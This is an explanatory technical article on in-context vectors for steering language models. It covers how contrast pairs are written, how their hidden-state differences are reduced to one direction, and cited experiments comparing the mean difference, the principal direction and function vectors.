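# In-context vectors: steering language models with differences between paired examples

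## What an in-context vector is and what it replaces

An in-context vector is a list of numbers that changes how a language model writes. To make one, a researcher collects a few pairs of texts that differ in one property, such as a toxic sentence and a polite rewrite of it, and runs both texts of each pair through the model. A short calculation condenses the differences between the model's internal states into a single direction. When the researcher later adds that direction to the internal states at every layer, the output becomes more polite. The prompt needs no examples, and the model's weights (the numbers set during training) don't change. Sheng Liu, Haotian Ye, Lei Xing and James Zou introduced the method in a paper released as a preprint in November 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

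### Learning from examples in the prompt

An in-context vector is a substitute for worked examples in a prompt. Language models can learn a task from a few such examples, an ability called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". The prompt doesn't name the task, and the model's weights don't change. Researchers call the examples demonstrations and the new input ("Corn") the query.

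Demonstrations take up time or memory, because the model must either process them again for every query or store its intermediate results for them. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measured the time on the open model LLaMA-3.1-8B. One query took 0.224 seconds with about thirty demonstrations in the prompt and 0.022 seconds with none. The demonstrations raised average accuracy on eight text-classification benchmarks from 63.5% to 82.7%. Five methods that replace the demonstrations with a vector took between 0.023 and 0.061 seconds per query, though in-context vectors were not among the methods tested. All such methods are meant to keep most of the accuracy while running nearly as fast as a prompt without demonstrations.

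An in-context vector also gives users more control over how strongly it affects the model. They can multiply the vector by a number before adding it to the model's hidden states, whereas they can only adjust a prompt's influence by rewording it and trying again.

### Tokens, layers, hidden states and attention

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists up through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list that represents one token at one layer is a hidden state. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the work of layer $\ell$ on a token as

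$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the hidden state from the layer below, $m_\ell$ is the output of a small neural network that processes each token separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's attention head $j$. The smallest Llama 2 model has 32 layers with 32 heads each. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

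Attention heads are the parts that move information from one token to another. To update a token, a head computes a score for that token and each one before it. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, then outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. This is how "Red" and "Green" can affect what follows "Corn →".

The formula above is a sum, so adding another vector to a hidden state is the same kind of operation the layer already performs. This is part of why such a crude-looking intervention can work without ruining the text.

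### The method in three steps

In *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in a form they credit to the original paper, whose four authors all co-wrote this one too. An example pair is the toxic sentence "Shut up, your plan is garbage" and the polite rewrite "I don't think your plan will work".

First, the model processes the two sentences separately, and the researcher records the hidden state of the last token at each layer. Subtracting the toxic sentence's states from the polite sentence's states gives a difference vector. The subtraction should cancel much of what the sentences share, such as the subject of someone's plan. The remaining difference includes the change in tone, along with features specific to this pair, such as a difference in length or the presence of the word "garbage".

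Several pairs help to separate the tone from the accidents, and so the next step is a summary. If $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are the difference vectors of $m$ pairs, the in-context vector is the direction $v$ of length one that makes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(v^\top d_i\right)^2$$

as large as possible. The product $v^\top d_i$ is large in size when $v$ and $d_i$ lie along the same line, so the calculation picks the line along which the differences are collectively strongest: their principal direction. With only one pair, that line is simply the line of its difference vector.

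The last step is addition. While the model works on a new text, the researcher replaces the hidden state $h_t$ of each token $t$ with

$$h_t + \alpha v$$

at every layer, each layer receiving its own part of the vector. The number $\alpha$ is the strength. Liu and colleagues then shrink or stretch the result to the length that $h_t$ had before, so that later layers receive numbers of the usual size.

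### Why a vector might stand in for examples

Hendel and colleagues tested whether one vector could replace a set of demonstrations. They proposed that a model's lower layers condense the demonstrations into a description of the task, which the upper layers apply to the query. The model could instead compare the query with each demonstration, since every layer has access to all of them. To test the simpler account, they ran a model on demonstrations followed by a dummy query ("Plum") and copied the hidden state of the final arrow at an intermediate layer. Then they ran the model on the real query without demonstrations and replaced the arrow's hidden state with the copied one. Over 18 simple tasks and several open models, this kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the copied state, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

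In a follow-up experiment, Hendel and colleagues left the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and inserted the state for a different task. In three such conflicts, the model performed the inserted task 77%, 78% and 95% of the time, so the state could override the examples as well as supplement them. All the tasks had one-token answers, however, and the experiment leaves open whether a single state would be enough for more complex tasks.

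Liu and colleagues offer a different argument, from the arithmetic of attention. Suppose that a prompt precedes a query, and consider one head as it updates one token of the query. The output is a weighted average over all the visible tokens, and any weighted average splits into the averages of its parts:

$$\text{Attn}(\text{prompt} + \text{query}) = (1-w)\,\text{Attn}(\text{prompt}) + w\,\text{Attn}(\text{query})$$

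In each term, the brackets show which tokens the head draws on. The weight $w$ is the share of attention that goes to the query's own tokens. If $s_i$ are the head's scores for the query tokens and $r_j$ its scores for the prompt tokens, then

$$w = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}}{\sum_i e^{s_i} + \sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

If the first sum comes to 3 and the second to 1, for example, $w$ is 0.75 and a quarter of the output comes from the prompt. Rearranging the identity isolates what the prompt contributes:

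$$\text{Attn}(\text{prompt} + \text{query}) = \text{Attn}(\text{query}) + (1-w)\left[\text{Attn}(\text{prompt}) - \text{Attn}(\text{query})\right]$$

The head's output with the prompt is its output without the prompt plus a shift. This is exact but less informative than it may seem, because any two vectors differ by some vector. The identity is also older than in-context vectors. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) uses it to analyse prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors for the attention heads to draw on, and *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) writes out how the weight depends on the head's scores.

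Because of that dependence, a fixed vector can only approximate the prompt's effect. The scores differ from token to token, and every head in every layer computes its own, so there is no single $w$. The expression in square brackets varies as well. A prompt therefore produces many different shifts, and an in-context vector replaces them all with one prepared direction per layer, at one strength.

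Results from Kwon and colleagues suggest that the approximation is rough. They computed the average difference between the hidden states with and without demonstrations and added this fixed vector for every query. Accuracy on their eight benchmarks averaged 55.7%, lower than the same model's 63.5% without demonstrations or an added vector. When they used a linear formula to compute a separate vector for each query, accuracy rose to 75.2%.

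This test probably understates what fixed vectors can do in general. Kwon and colleagues added the vector at the final layer, after which only the linear scoring of next tokens remains. A fixed vector added there changes each label's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the query. A vector added at an earlier layer still passes through layers whose response depends on the query. Consistent with this, Todd and colleagues found that their vectors had large effects in the early and middle layers and much smaller ones in the late layers.

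The experiments of Hendel and of Kwon also differ from the method because they start from a model that has demonstrations in its prompt. To produce an in-context vector for politeness, the model processes a toxic sentence and a polite one separately, and never infers a task from examples. It is plausible that the difference between the two sentences points in the same direction as the shift from a prompt full of such pairs, but only results with the vectors themselves can establish this, not the identity or the copied hidden states.

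### The method among its contemporaries

Several groups arrived at similar ideas within weeks of each other in late 2023. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) both list in-context vectors, task vectors and function vectors as concurrent work.

Hendel and colleagues' task vector is the hidden state copied in the experiment above. It replaces a hidden state at one layer, whereas an in-context vector is added to the hidden states at every layer. Todd and colleagues' function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads, selected for their causal effect on the answer, and is usually added at a single layer. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023) set out a wider programme of the same name for finding and controlling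 concepts such as honesty in the joint activity of many neurons. In-context vectors are one technique of that type.

Function vectors are distinctive because of how their heads are selected. Todd and colleagues first record each head's average output over many prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Next they give the model prompts with shuffled answers, so the examples no longer show a consistent rule. They replace one head's output with its recorded average and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. They repeat this for every head, average the effects over tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they keep 10 of the 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. They add it to the final token's hidden state about a third of the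 way through the model's layers.

The search works well on the tasks it was designed for. Across six word tasks with no examples in the prompt, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding an average of whole hidden states reached only 9.5%. These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. But the search is slow. Kwon and colleagues found that extracting a function vector took 199 seconds, compared with 28 for a task vector.

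Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, call function vectors bottom-up and in-context vectors top-down. A function vector comes from particular components that have been shown to matter, while an in-context vector comes from the overall difference between two states, with no attempt to find out which components produced it.

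The use of these names has since become inconsistent. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses "function vector" for the difference between average hidden states with and without demonstrations, with no selection of heads. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) uses "task vector" for much the same quantity. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check the formula each one uses.

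### Behavioural tasks and mapping tasks

Researchers test these vectors on roughly two kinds of task. A behavioural task requires a general property of the output, such as politeness or positive sentiment, which many different sentences could satisfy. A mapping task has a specific right answer for each input, such as Paris for France or "cold" for "hot". Brumley and colleagues, who call the mapping tasks "functional", score them by whether the first word of the output matches the first word of the correct answer. For behavioural tasks, they use a classifier that judges whether the text as a whole is safe or positive.

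Behavioural tasks and mapping tasks require different things from a vector. Pushing every sentence in the same direction may be enough to make a model more polite. To make a model name capitals, the push has to bring out a different word for each country, so the vector must prompt the model to use knowledge that the vector does not contain. Brumley and colleagues found in-context vectors stronger on behavioural tasks and function vectors stronger on mapping tasks. Some tasks are harder to classify. Capitalising the first letter of a word looks like a matter of style, but each word has only one correct capitalised form, and they count it as a mapping task.

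## Writing the pairs and taking the differences

An in-context vector is computed from paired texts called contrast pairs. To teach formality, a researcher might pair "hey can u send me the report by friday, thx" with "Could you please send me the report by Friday? Thank you." To teach capital cities, the researcher might pair "France" with "Paris". The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the results can be very different. Even for a single task, whether the vector has any effect can depend on how the pairs are laid out.

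### From two texts to one difference

The model processes the two texts in separate runs, so an input never appears beside its output. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which adapts the method to ordinary prompts with examples, describes the original as meant specifically for alignment tasks in natural language, where the goal is to change how a model behaves. A pair like "France" and "Paris" does not quite fit that purpose.

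The researcher records the last token's hidden state at every layer, which in Meta's open model Llama 2-Chat 7B means 32 lists of 4,096 numbers per text, and subtracts layer by layer:

$$d_\ell = h_\ell(\text{formal text}) - h_\ell(\text{informal text})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the last token's hidden state at layer $\ell$, and $d_\ell$ is that layer's part of the difference vector. Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, and at some layer the formal text gave (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) and the informal one (0.1, 0.4, 0.3). The difference would be (0.8, 0, −0.1). The middle number cancels because it is the same for both texts.

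The method uses the last token because a token's hidden state in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden state of "Could" therefore contains nothing about the words after it, whereas the last token can draw on the whole text. *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a later application of the method by the same four researchers who introduced it, gives this reason. Using the last token also avoids a matching problem. The formal message has more words than the informal one, so most of its tokens have no natural partner, but every text has exactly one last token. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two related methods that also read the last token: contrastive activation addition, which averages the differences at a single layer, and representation engineering,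 which uses the last token by default.

The drawback is that a hidden state reflects the token at its position as well as the text before it. If the informal message ends in "thx" and the formal one in a full stop, part of the difference between their hidden states comes from those two tokens. Ending both texts with the same token would remove the most obvious part of this effect.

Other researchers have changed how the hidden states are extracted and compared. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) records the hidden state of every token in the desired and undesired texts, matches each desired token to the undesired token with the most similar hidden state, and subtracts within each match. If the matched tokens are alike, the difference should come mostly from their context. To reproduce an individual user's style, *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) averages the hidden states of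 all the tokens in each answer before subtracting. This prevents any single token from dominating the result, but the average includes early tokens that carry little information about the text as a whole.

### What a pair cancels and what it leaves in

Ideally, the two texts in a pair differ in only one respect. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) gives the example of subtracting the hidden state for "Alice saw Carol" from the one for "Alice saw Bob". The shared structure cancels, leaving the distinction between Bob and Carol.

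In practice, the words that a pair shares don't cancel completely. The layers combine each word with its context, so a hidden state isn't a sum of fixed contributions from each word. The word "report" may affect the hidden state differently in a slangy message than in a formal one, and that difference remains after the subtraction.

The two messages about the report also differ in length, punctuation and the use of "please". Some of these differences are part of formality, and others are accidental. Adding pairs averages out the accidental differences that vary from pair to pair, but not those that recur in every pair. If every formal text is longer than its informal partner, the summary of the differences will include whatever the model associates with longer texts.

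When a language model writes the pairs, it is hard to avoid accidental differences that recur across them. For detoxification, Brumley and colleagues took toxic sentences from an existing collection and had GPT-4 rewrite each one respectfully, which gave 1,057 pairs. Only one side of each pair is therefore in GPT-4's prose, so the difference may include a push towards GPT-4's style as well as towards politeness. Their sentiment pairs are better matched in this respect because GPT-4 wrote both sides. It condensed each of 1,000 one-star reviews to at most 25 words, then rewrote the condensed version as a positive review.

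In the vision-language study, Liu and colleagues took accurate image captions and had a GPT model write versions with false details. They then ran the vision-language model on each image twice, once with each caption. Because both runs use the same image, much of its effect should cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The researchers used 50 such examples and kept the resulting vectors fixed across all their benchmarks.

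### Three ways to write a pair

Researchers have used at least three layouts. The table shows them with the examples above and a sum.

| Layout and task | Undesired text | Desired text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, formality | hey can u send me the report by friday, thx | Could you please send me the report by Friday? Thank you. |
| Plain, capitals | France | Paris |
| Question and answer, capitals | Q: France A: marble kettle | Q: France A: Paris |
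| Opposite instructions, reasoning | Solve the mathematics problem with direct answering. What is 17 × 6? | Solve the mathematics problem with step-by-step detailed reasoning. What is 17 × 6? |

The plain layout suits formality much better than it suits capitals. Each formal or informal text is a complete example of its style, but when the model reads "Paris" by itself, nothing indicates that Paris is the answer to a question about France. The difference between the two words will include the difference between countries and cities, along with everything else that distinguishes France from Paris. Using many countries might isolate the relation between a country and its capital, but no input contains an example of that relation.

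Brumley and colleagues therefore write each mapping task as a question with the answer on a new line. The desired text gives the correct answer, and the undesired text gives one to five random words. Both texts contain the question, so its contribution can largely cancel in the subtraction. The desired text also contains both input and output, so the last token's hidden state can reflect the relation between them. But because the undesired answers are random, some of the difference may represent answering sensibly in general rather than a specific task such as naming capitals.

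In Fractional Reasoning, Liu and colleagues make each pair by placing the same query after each of two opposite instructions, as in the table's last row. They reuse those instructions for many queries. Both texts in a pair end in the same token, which deals with the "thx" problem, and the researcher doesn't need to write any answers. But because the instructions never change, any peculiarity of the phrase "direct answering" recurs in every pair. The approach also assumes that reading an instruction changes the model's hidden states in much the same way as following it.

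Liu and colleagues used no pairs in one case, when they wanted a model to reflect on a solution it already had. The inputs were much longer, and the researchers used the hidden states of the input with the reflection prompt directly as the vector.

### The capitalisation test

Brumley and colleagues saw how much the layout matters when they tried to teach Llama 2-Chat 7B to capitalise the first letter of a word. They first used the original method, with five plain pairs such as "apple" and "Apple". They expected this to work because the original paper had reported that in-context vectors could change text formatting, including first-letter capitals.

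The model was right 28.8% of the time without a vector and 25.9% of the time with the vector made from plain pairs. When Brumley and colleagues switched to question-and-answer pairs, accuracy rose to 66.5%. With the function vector for the same task, it was 97.1%.

The simplest explanation for the jump is that the test had a question-and-answer layout. The model received a word after "Q:" and had to continue after "A:", just as in the second set of pairs. Brumley and colleagues conclude that in-context vectors overfit to the style of the pairs, working well in settings that closely resemble it and poorly elsewhere. The number of pairs may also have contributed, since Brumley and colleagues specify five for the plain layout but searched for the best number for each task in their main experiments.

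The remaining gap to the function vector could partly reflect the token at which each method reads the model's activations. The last token of "Q: apple A: Apple" is the end of the answer, where the model is already predicting what follows. The prompts behind a function vector stop at "A:", where the model is about to produce the answer. A vector meant to bring out an answer might well work better if it is taken at that point.

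Brumley and colleagues found that on behavioural tasks, the question-and-answer layout could destroy a model's fluency even at small steering strengths, although the vectors still carried information about the task. For example, when the open model Pythia 6.9B was supposed to detoxify a sentence, it wrote "A:" on line after line, apparently reproducing the layout of the pairs. Pairs without this layout restored much of the fluency but steered somewhat less strongly.

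Brumley and colleagues chose question-and-answer pairs for mapping tasks and plain pairs for behavioural ones. This is sensible if the aim is to give the method its best chance on each task, but it means their comparison of the two kinds of task uses vectors built in different ways. If they had used plain pairs throughout, in-context vectors would have looked worse on at least one mapping task.

### Sensitivity to the sample of pairs

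Even with the layout fixed, the choice of examples matters. Brumley and colleagues extracted in-context vectors for the same task from different samples of pairs, keeping the number of pairs and the strength constant. The effects on performance varied greatly, most visibly when the task was to turn negative sentiment into positive.

A simple model shows why this is to be expected with few pairs. The usual measure of whether two vectors $a$ and $b$ point the same way is their cosine similarity,

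$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Suppose that every difference vector is the sum of a shared part $s$ and an accident of similar size each time, with the accidents unrelated to $s$ and to one another. If a single difference vector has a cosine similarity of $c$ with $s$, then the mean difference over $m$ pairs has a similarity of roughly

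$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{1}{c^2} - 1\right)}}$$

With $c = 0.3$, this comes to 0.58 for five pairs, 0.91 for 50 and 0.97 for 150. Two researchers who each drew their own five pairs would get vectors with a similarity of only about 0.33. With $c = 0.7$, five pairs already give 0.91, so the number of pairs a task needs depends heavily on how well its difference vectors agree. Accidental differences that recur in every pair are part of $s$ in this model, so adding pairs doesn't reduce them.

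Measurements agree fairly well with this. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) compared the mean difference over 500 contrast pairs with mean differences over random subsets of those pairs, for each of 36 behaviours. For most behaviours, the similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These values are slightly inflated because each subset is part of the set it is compared with. Behaviours that responded better to their vectors needed fewer pairs.

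By this standard, five plain pairs are very few. Some of the volatility Brumley and colleagues observed could be sampling error, which more pairs would reduce. They had 1,000 pairs available in their sentiment collection.

### Agreement as a predictor

More pairs give a more stable vector, but a stable vector doesn't necessarily work. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for a property of the pairs that would predict whether a vector would work. Their 36 behaviours come from multiple-choice datasets about the character of AI assistants. One item offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. Both texts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the letter at the end, which selects one of the options. These pairs come close to the ideal because that letter is a single token.

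Braun and colleagues recorded the hidden states at that letter in Llama 2-Chat 7B, computed the mean difference over 250 pairs and added it at layer 13. They tested the model on 500 new questions per behaviour, measuring how much the vector raised the difference between the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and its score for the other answer.

The vectors worked on average, but they moved the gap in the wrong direction for about a third of all questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

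Much of this variation is explained by how similar the difference vectors are in direction. Braun and colleagues measured this by averaging the cosine similarity between each difference vector and the mean difference. Behaviours with a higher average had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, many difference vectors were nearly perpendicular to the mean, so a single direction poorly summarises what the pairs have in common, if anything.

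A second measurement gave much the same result. Braun and colleagues drew a line through the average hidden state of the desired texts and the average of the undesired ones, and located every text along it. They measured separation as

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ their variances. For the most steerable behaviours, the groups formed two distinct clusters. For the least steerable, they overlapped.

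The groups might overlap only because the mean difference is the wrong direction and a better one exists. Braun found directions that separated the groups almost completely, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence, however, because Braun fitted those directions to the same 1,000 hidden states used to show the separation. Each state has 4,096 numbers, so some direction will separate almost any division of 1,000 states into two groups, including a random one.

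Agreement is an appealing diagnostic because a researcher can compute it from the pairs before steering anything, but it is informative about behaviours rather than layouts. Braun and colleagues also compared seven layouts, formed by adding or omitting a filled-in answer, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour from different layouts had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some pointed in almost unrelated directions. Yet all seven layouts had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best.

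The layouts with an instruction produced the highest agreement between difference vectors. Braun's thesis reports that when the text in these layouts stopped before the answer, ten pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.95 to the full vector on most behaviours. The vectors from these layouts steered no better than the rest. Agreement was probably high because the same instruction appeared in every pair, so the difference vectors all reflected its wording as well as the behaviour. Opposite instructions, as used in Fractional Reasoning, should also produce high agreement, which isn't a sign that the vector will work.

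Brumley and colleagues' capitalisation result looks somewhat unusual compared with the results from the seven layouts. Changing the layout turned failure into moderate success in the capitalisation task, but it made little difference on average in the multiple-choice experiments. This may be partly because all seven layouts contain the full question in the form the test uses, so none differs from the test as much as a lone "Apple" differs from a question with an answer to fill in.

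All of this evidence on agreement comes from one model, multiple-choice questions and mean differences at one layer. An in-context vector instead uses the principal direction, acts at every layer and usually has to shape whole sentences. Braun and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to other methods that add a fixed vector, but they did not test this. Any method that adds one direction needs the pairs to share one, but how closely they must agree for an in-context vector to work is unknown.

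## Reducing the differences to one direction

Ten contrast pairs give ten distinct difference vectors, but the researcher needs a single vector to add to the model. An in-context vector is the principal direction of these differences, rather than their average, which is called the mean difference. The two often point in almost the same direction, but they can be at right angles, and one small step in the calculation can determine which. Papers and software libraries handle that step differently, usually without mentioning it.

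### What the principal direction maximises

In Fractional Reasoning, Liu and colleagues choose the unit vector $v$ that maximizes the average of $(v^\top d_i)^2$ over the $m$ difference vectors $d_i$, where $v^\top d_i$ is the extent of $d_i$ along $v$. Without the limit on length, making a vector longer could increase this average.

Suppose there are two pairs, with differences (3, 1) and (2, −1). The direction (1, 0) scores (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5, and (0, 1) scores 1. The best direction, about (0.996, 0.090), tilts slightly away from the first axis and scores 6.55. The mean difference, (2.5, 0), lies exactly along that axis.

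The tilt comes from the way the calculation weights the pairs. The winning direction satisfies

$$\lambda v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(v^\top d_i\right) d_i$$

where $\lambda$ is its score. The right-hand side adds up the difference vectors after multiplying each by its own extent along $v$. Here (3, 1) gets a weight of about 3.1 and (2, −1) a weight of about 1.9, so the result leans towards the longer vector. The mean difference gives both the same weight.

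A single long difference can even determine the principal direction by itself. If nine pairs give (1, 0) and a tenth gives (0, 4), the direction (1, 0) scores 0.9 and (0, 1) scores 1.6, so the principal direction is (0, 1), the direction of the tenth pair. The mean difference is (0.9, 0.4), which still has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with (1, 0). A rewrite that changes far more than the others could have this effect. Scaling every difference to length one beforehand would prevent it in this example.

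The mean and the principal direction also treat reversed pairs differently. If a researcher swaps the two texts of a pair by mistake, its difference vector points backwards and cancels a correct pair in the mean. In the principal direction, the reversed vector gets a negative weight, which flips it back, so the pair still counts as support. This protects against labelling mistakes, but it also hides real disagreement. If half the difference vectors point one way and half point the opposite way, the mean shrinks to zero, while the principal direction scores as highly as if they all agreed.

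When the difference vectors all have the same length and the same positive similarity to one another, the principal direction weights them equally, so it is the direction of the mean difference. This is nearly the case when each vector is a shared part plus unrelated variation of similar size across pairs. The estimates of how many pairs make a mean difference stable therefore apply to the principal direction too, as long as the calculation doesn't subtract the mean first.

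### Choosing the sign

Because of the squaring, $v$ and $-v$ have the same score, so the software may return either. One makes a text more polite and the other makes it ruder. To choose between them, the researcher can take the dot product of $v$ with the mean difference and flip $v$ if the result is negative.

Liu and colleagues' formula for Fractional Reasoning has no rule for choosing the sign of $v$, but their main results hardly depend on one. They drew strengths evenly from −0.15 to 0.15 and combined the answers, so replacing $v$ with $-v$ would have given the same spread of behaviour. The sign is right in their published examples. Llama-3.1-8B worked through a problem about an interrupted download at a strength of 0.12 and reached the correct answer of 160 minutes, while at −0.12 it gave a wrong answer with no working.

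The sign may matter more in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* by Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025). They subtracted hidden states for poor reasoning from hidden states for successful reasoning, and reported results for the principal directions of these differences. A positive strength should therefore help, but on grade-school mathematics problems the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct improved at negative strengths. One possible reason is that the calculation returned the vector with its sign reversed. Another is that the vector doesn't represent good reasoning and improves the answers in some other way. One of their schemes used strings of 75 random characters as a stand-in for poor reasoning, and these differ from a worked problem in almost every respect.

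### Subtracting the mean

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard procedure for finding principal directions, begins by subtracting the average of the data from every data point, a step called centring. In most applications, the analyst wants to know how the data vary around the average. With contrast pairs, however, the average of the differences is the shared shift that the vector is supposed to capture, and centring removes it.

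For example, three pairs might have the differences (4, 1), (4, 0) and (4, −1). All three move by 4 along the first axis and differ only along the second. Subtracting their mean, (4, 0), leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1). The two axes then score as follows.

| Direction | Score on the raw differences | Score after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 16 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The raw differences give the direction (1, 0), which is the shift the pairs share. The centred differences give (0, 1), which is perpendicular to it. Adding (0, 1) to a hidden state would move it along the only axis on which the pairs have no shift in common. The rule for choosing the sign also fails, because the dot product of (0, 1) with the mean difference is zero.

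More generally, if $\bar d$ is the mean difference, every direction's score splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(u^\top d_i\right)^2 = \left(u^\top \bar d\right)^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(u^\top (d_i - \bar d)\right)^2$$

The first part is largest in the direction of the mean difference. The second is the variance along $u$, which centred PCA maximises. Fractional Reasoning maximises the sum of the two. Gallagher, O’Sullivan and Palacios (2020) make the same point about data analysis in general in *The Effect of Data Centering on PCA Models*. Without centring, the first component has to account for the mean of the data as well as the variation, so it can point towards the mean without being equal to it.

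Leaving the mean in therefore doesn't guarantee that the direction follows the shared shift. For the differences (1, 2), (1, 0) and (1, −2), the shared shift scores 1 and the second axis scores 2.67, so the uncentred direction is (0, 1). If the second components shrink from ±2 to ±1, the second axis scores 0.67 and the direction becomes (1, 0). At some point as they shrink, the direction abruptly turns by 90 degrees, although the mean difference stays at (1, 0).

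This happens more easily when the pairs agree less. If each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the shared shift, the shift accounts for only 9% of the average squared length of the differences. Any other single direction that accounts for more than 9% would then displace it as the principal direction, and texts that vary in topic or length might well produce one. With a similarity of 0.7, the shift accounts for 49%, and nearly all the remaining variation would have to lie along one line to exceed that. Braun and colleagues linked low agreement between pairs to unreliable mean differences, and it poses this additional risk when a principal direction is used.

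*Two bugs in repeng*, a Substack post by bamdad, describes an extreme case of the centring problem in repeng, an open-source Python library for making steering vectors. Every pair had the same desired text, "Tell me about oceans.", while the undesired texts varied over a list of other words. The mean difference contained everything that distinguishes oceans from the other words, so centring removed this and left only variation among the other words. At every layer, the direction repeng returned had a similarity of 1.000 with the main direction of variation among the undesired texts alone.

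The directions computed from two halves of the data had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for mean differences, which showed that the result had little to do with oceans. This is one user's report, and bamdad makes no claim about pairs in which both texts vary. But the failure follows from arithmetic alone, so it should occur with any model whenever one side of the pairs is constant and the software centres the differences.

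If a routine always centres its input, a programmer can still get the uncentred direction by supplying each difference together with its negative. The mean of the doubled set is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. Some steering code does this.

"Mean-centring" also has a different meaning in this field. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, average the hidden states for a set of target texts, then subtract the average over the model's training texts. They report that the resulting vectors are effective, for example at steering away from toxic text. Their subtraction removes what all texts have in common and keeps what is special about the target, much as a mean difference does. Centring a set of difference vectors instead subtracts their mean, which removes what is special about the target.

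### Whether the mean difference is the better summary

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue for using the mean difference. They consider an ideal case in which the hidden state of the desired text always equals that of the undesired text plus a constant vector $v^*$. Every difference, and therefore the mean, is then $v^*$. They argue that PCA fails in this case because it finds the direction of greatest variance, and identical differences have no variance.

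That objection applies only to the centred version. In the same ideal case, the score in Fractional Reasoning is $(u^\top v^*)^2$, which is largest when $u$ lies along $v^*$. The uncentred principal direction therefore recovers the ideal shift, apart from its sign and length.

Im and Li also prove a more general result. Suppose a researcher wants the vector that, when added to the undesired hidden states, brings them as close as possible to the desired ones in average squared distance. That average is

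$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|d_i - v\|^2 = \|\bar d - v\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|d_i - \bar d\|^2$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $v$, and it is zero when $v$ is the mean difference.

This result does count against the uncentred direction, which solves a slightly different problem: minimising the average of $\|d_i - a_i v\|^2$, where each pair has its own multiple $a_i$, which may be negative. Researchers usually steer a model by adding the same multiple of the vector to every text, and the mean difference solves the problem that matches this use. But the theorem concerns distances between hidden states, and a vector that minimises them need not have the best effect on what the model writes.

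To test the theory, Im and Li compared four ways of computing a steering vector on Llama 2-Chat 7B, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and accepting correction. The four vectors were the mean difference, the principal direction of the differences, the principal direction of the hidden states themselves, and the direction a trained classifier used to separate desired from undesired texts. They applied each vector at layer 13 and chose its multiplier on separate validation questions. Accuracy in the table is the share of questions on which the model picked the answer that shows the behaviour, averaged over the seven behaviours. A good vector should raise accuracy when added and lower it when subtracted.

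| Summary of the pairs | Accuracy, vector added | Accuracy, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 74.9% | 18.3% |
| Principal direction of the differences | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Principal direction of the hidden states | 53.1% | 44.6% |
| Classifier direction | 56.9% | 28.0% |

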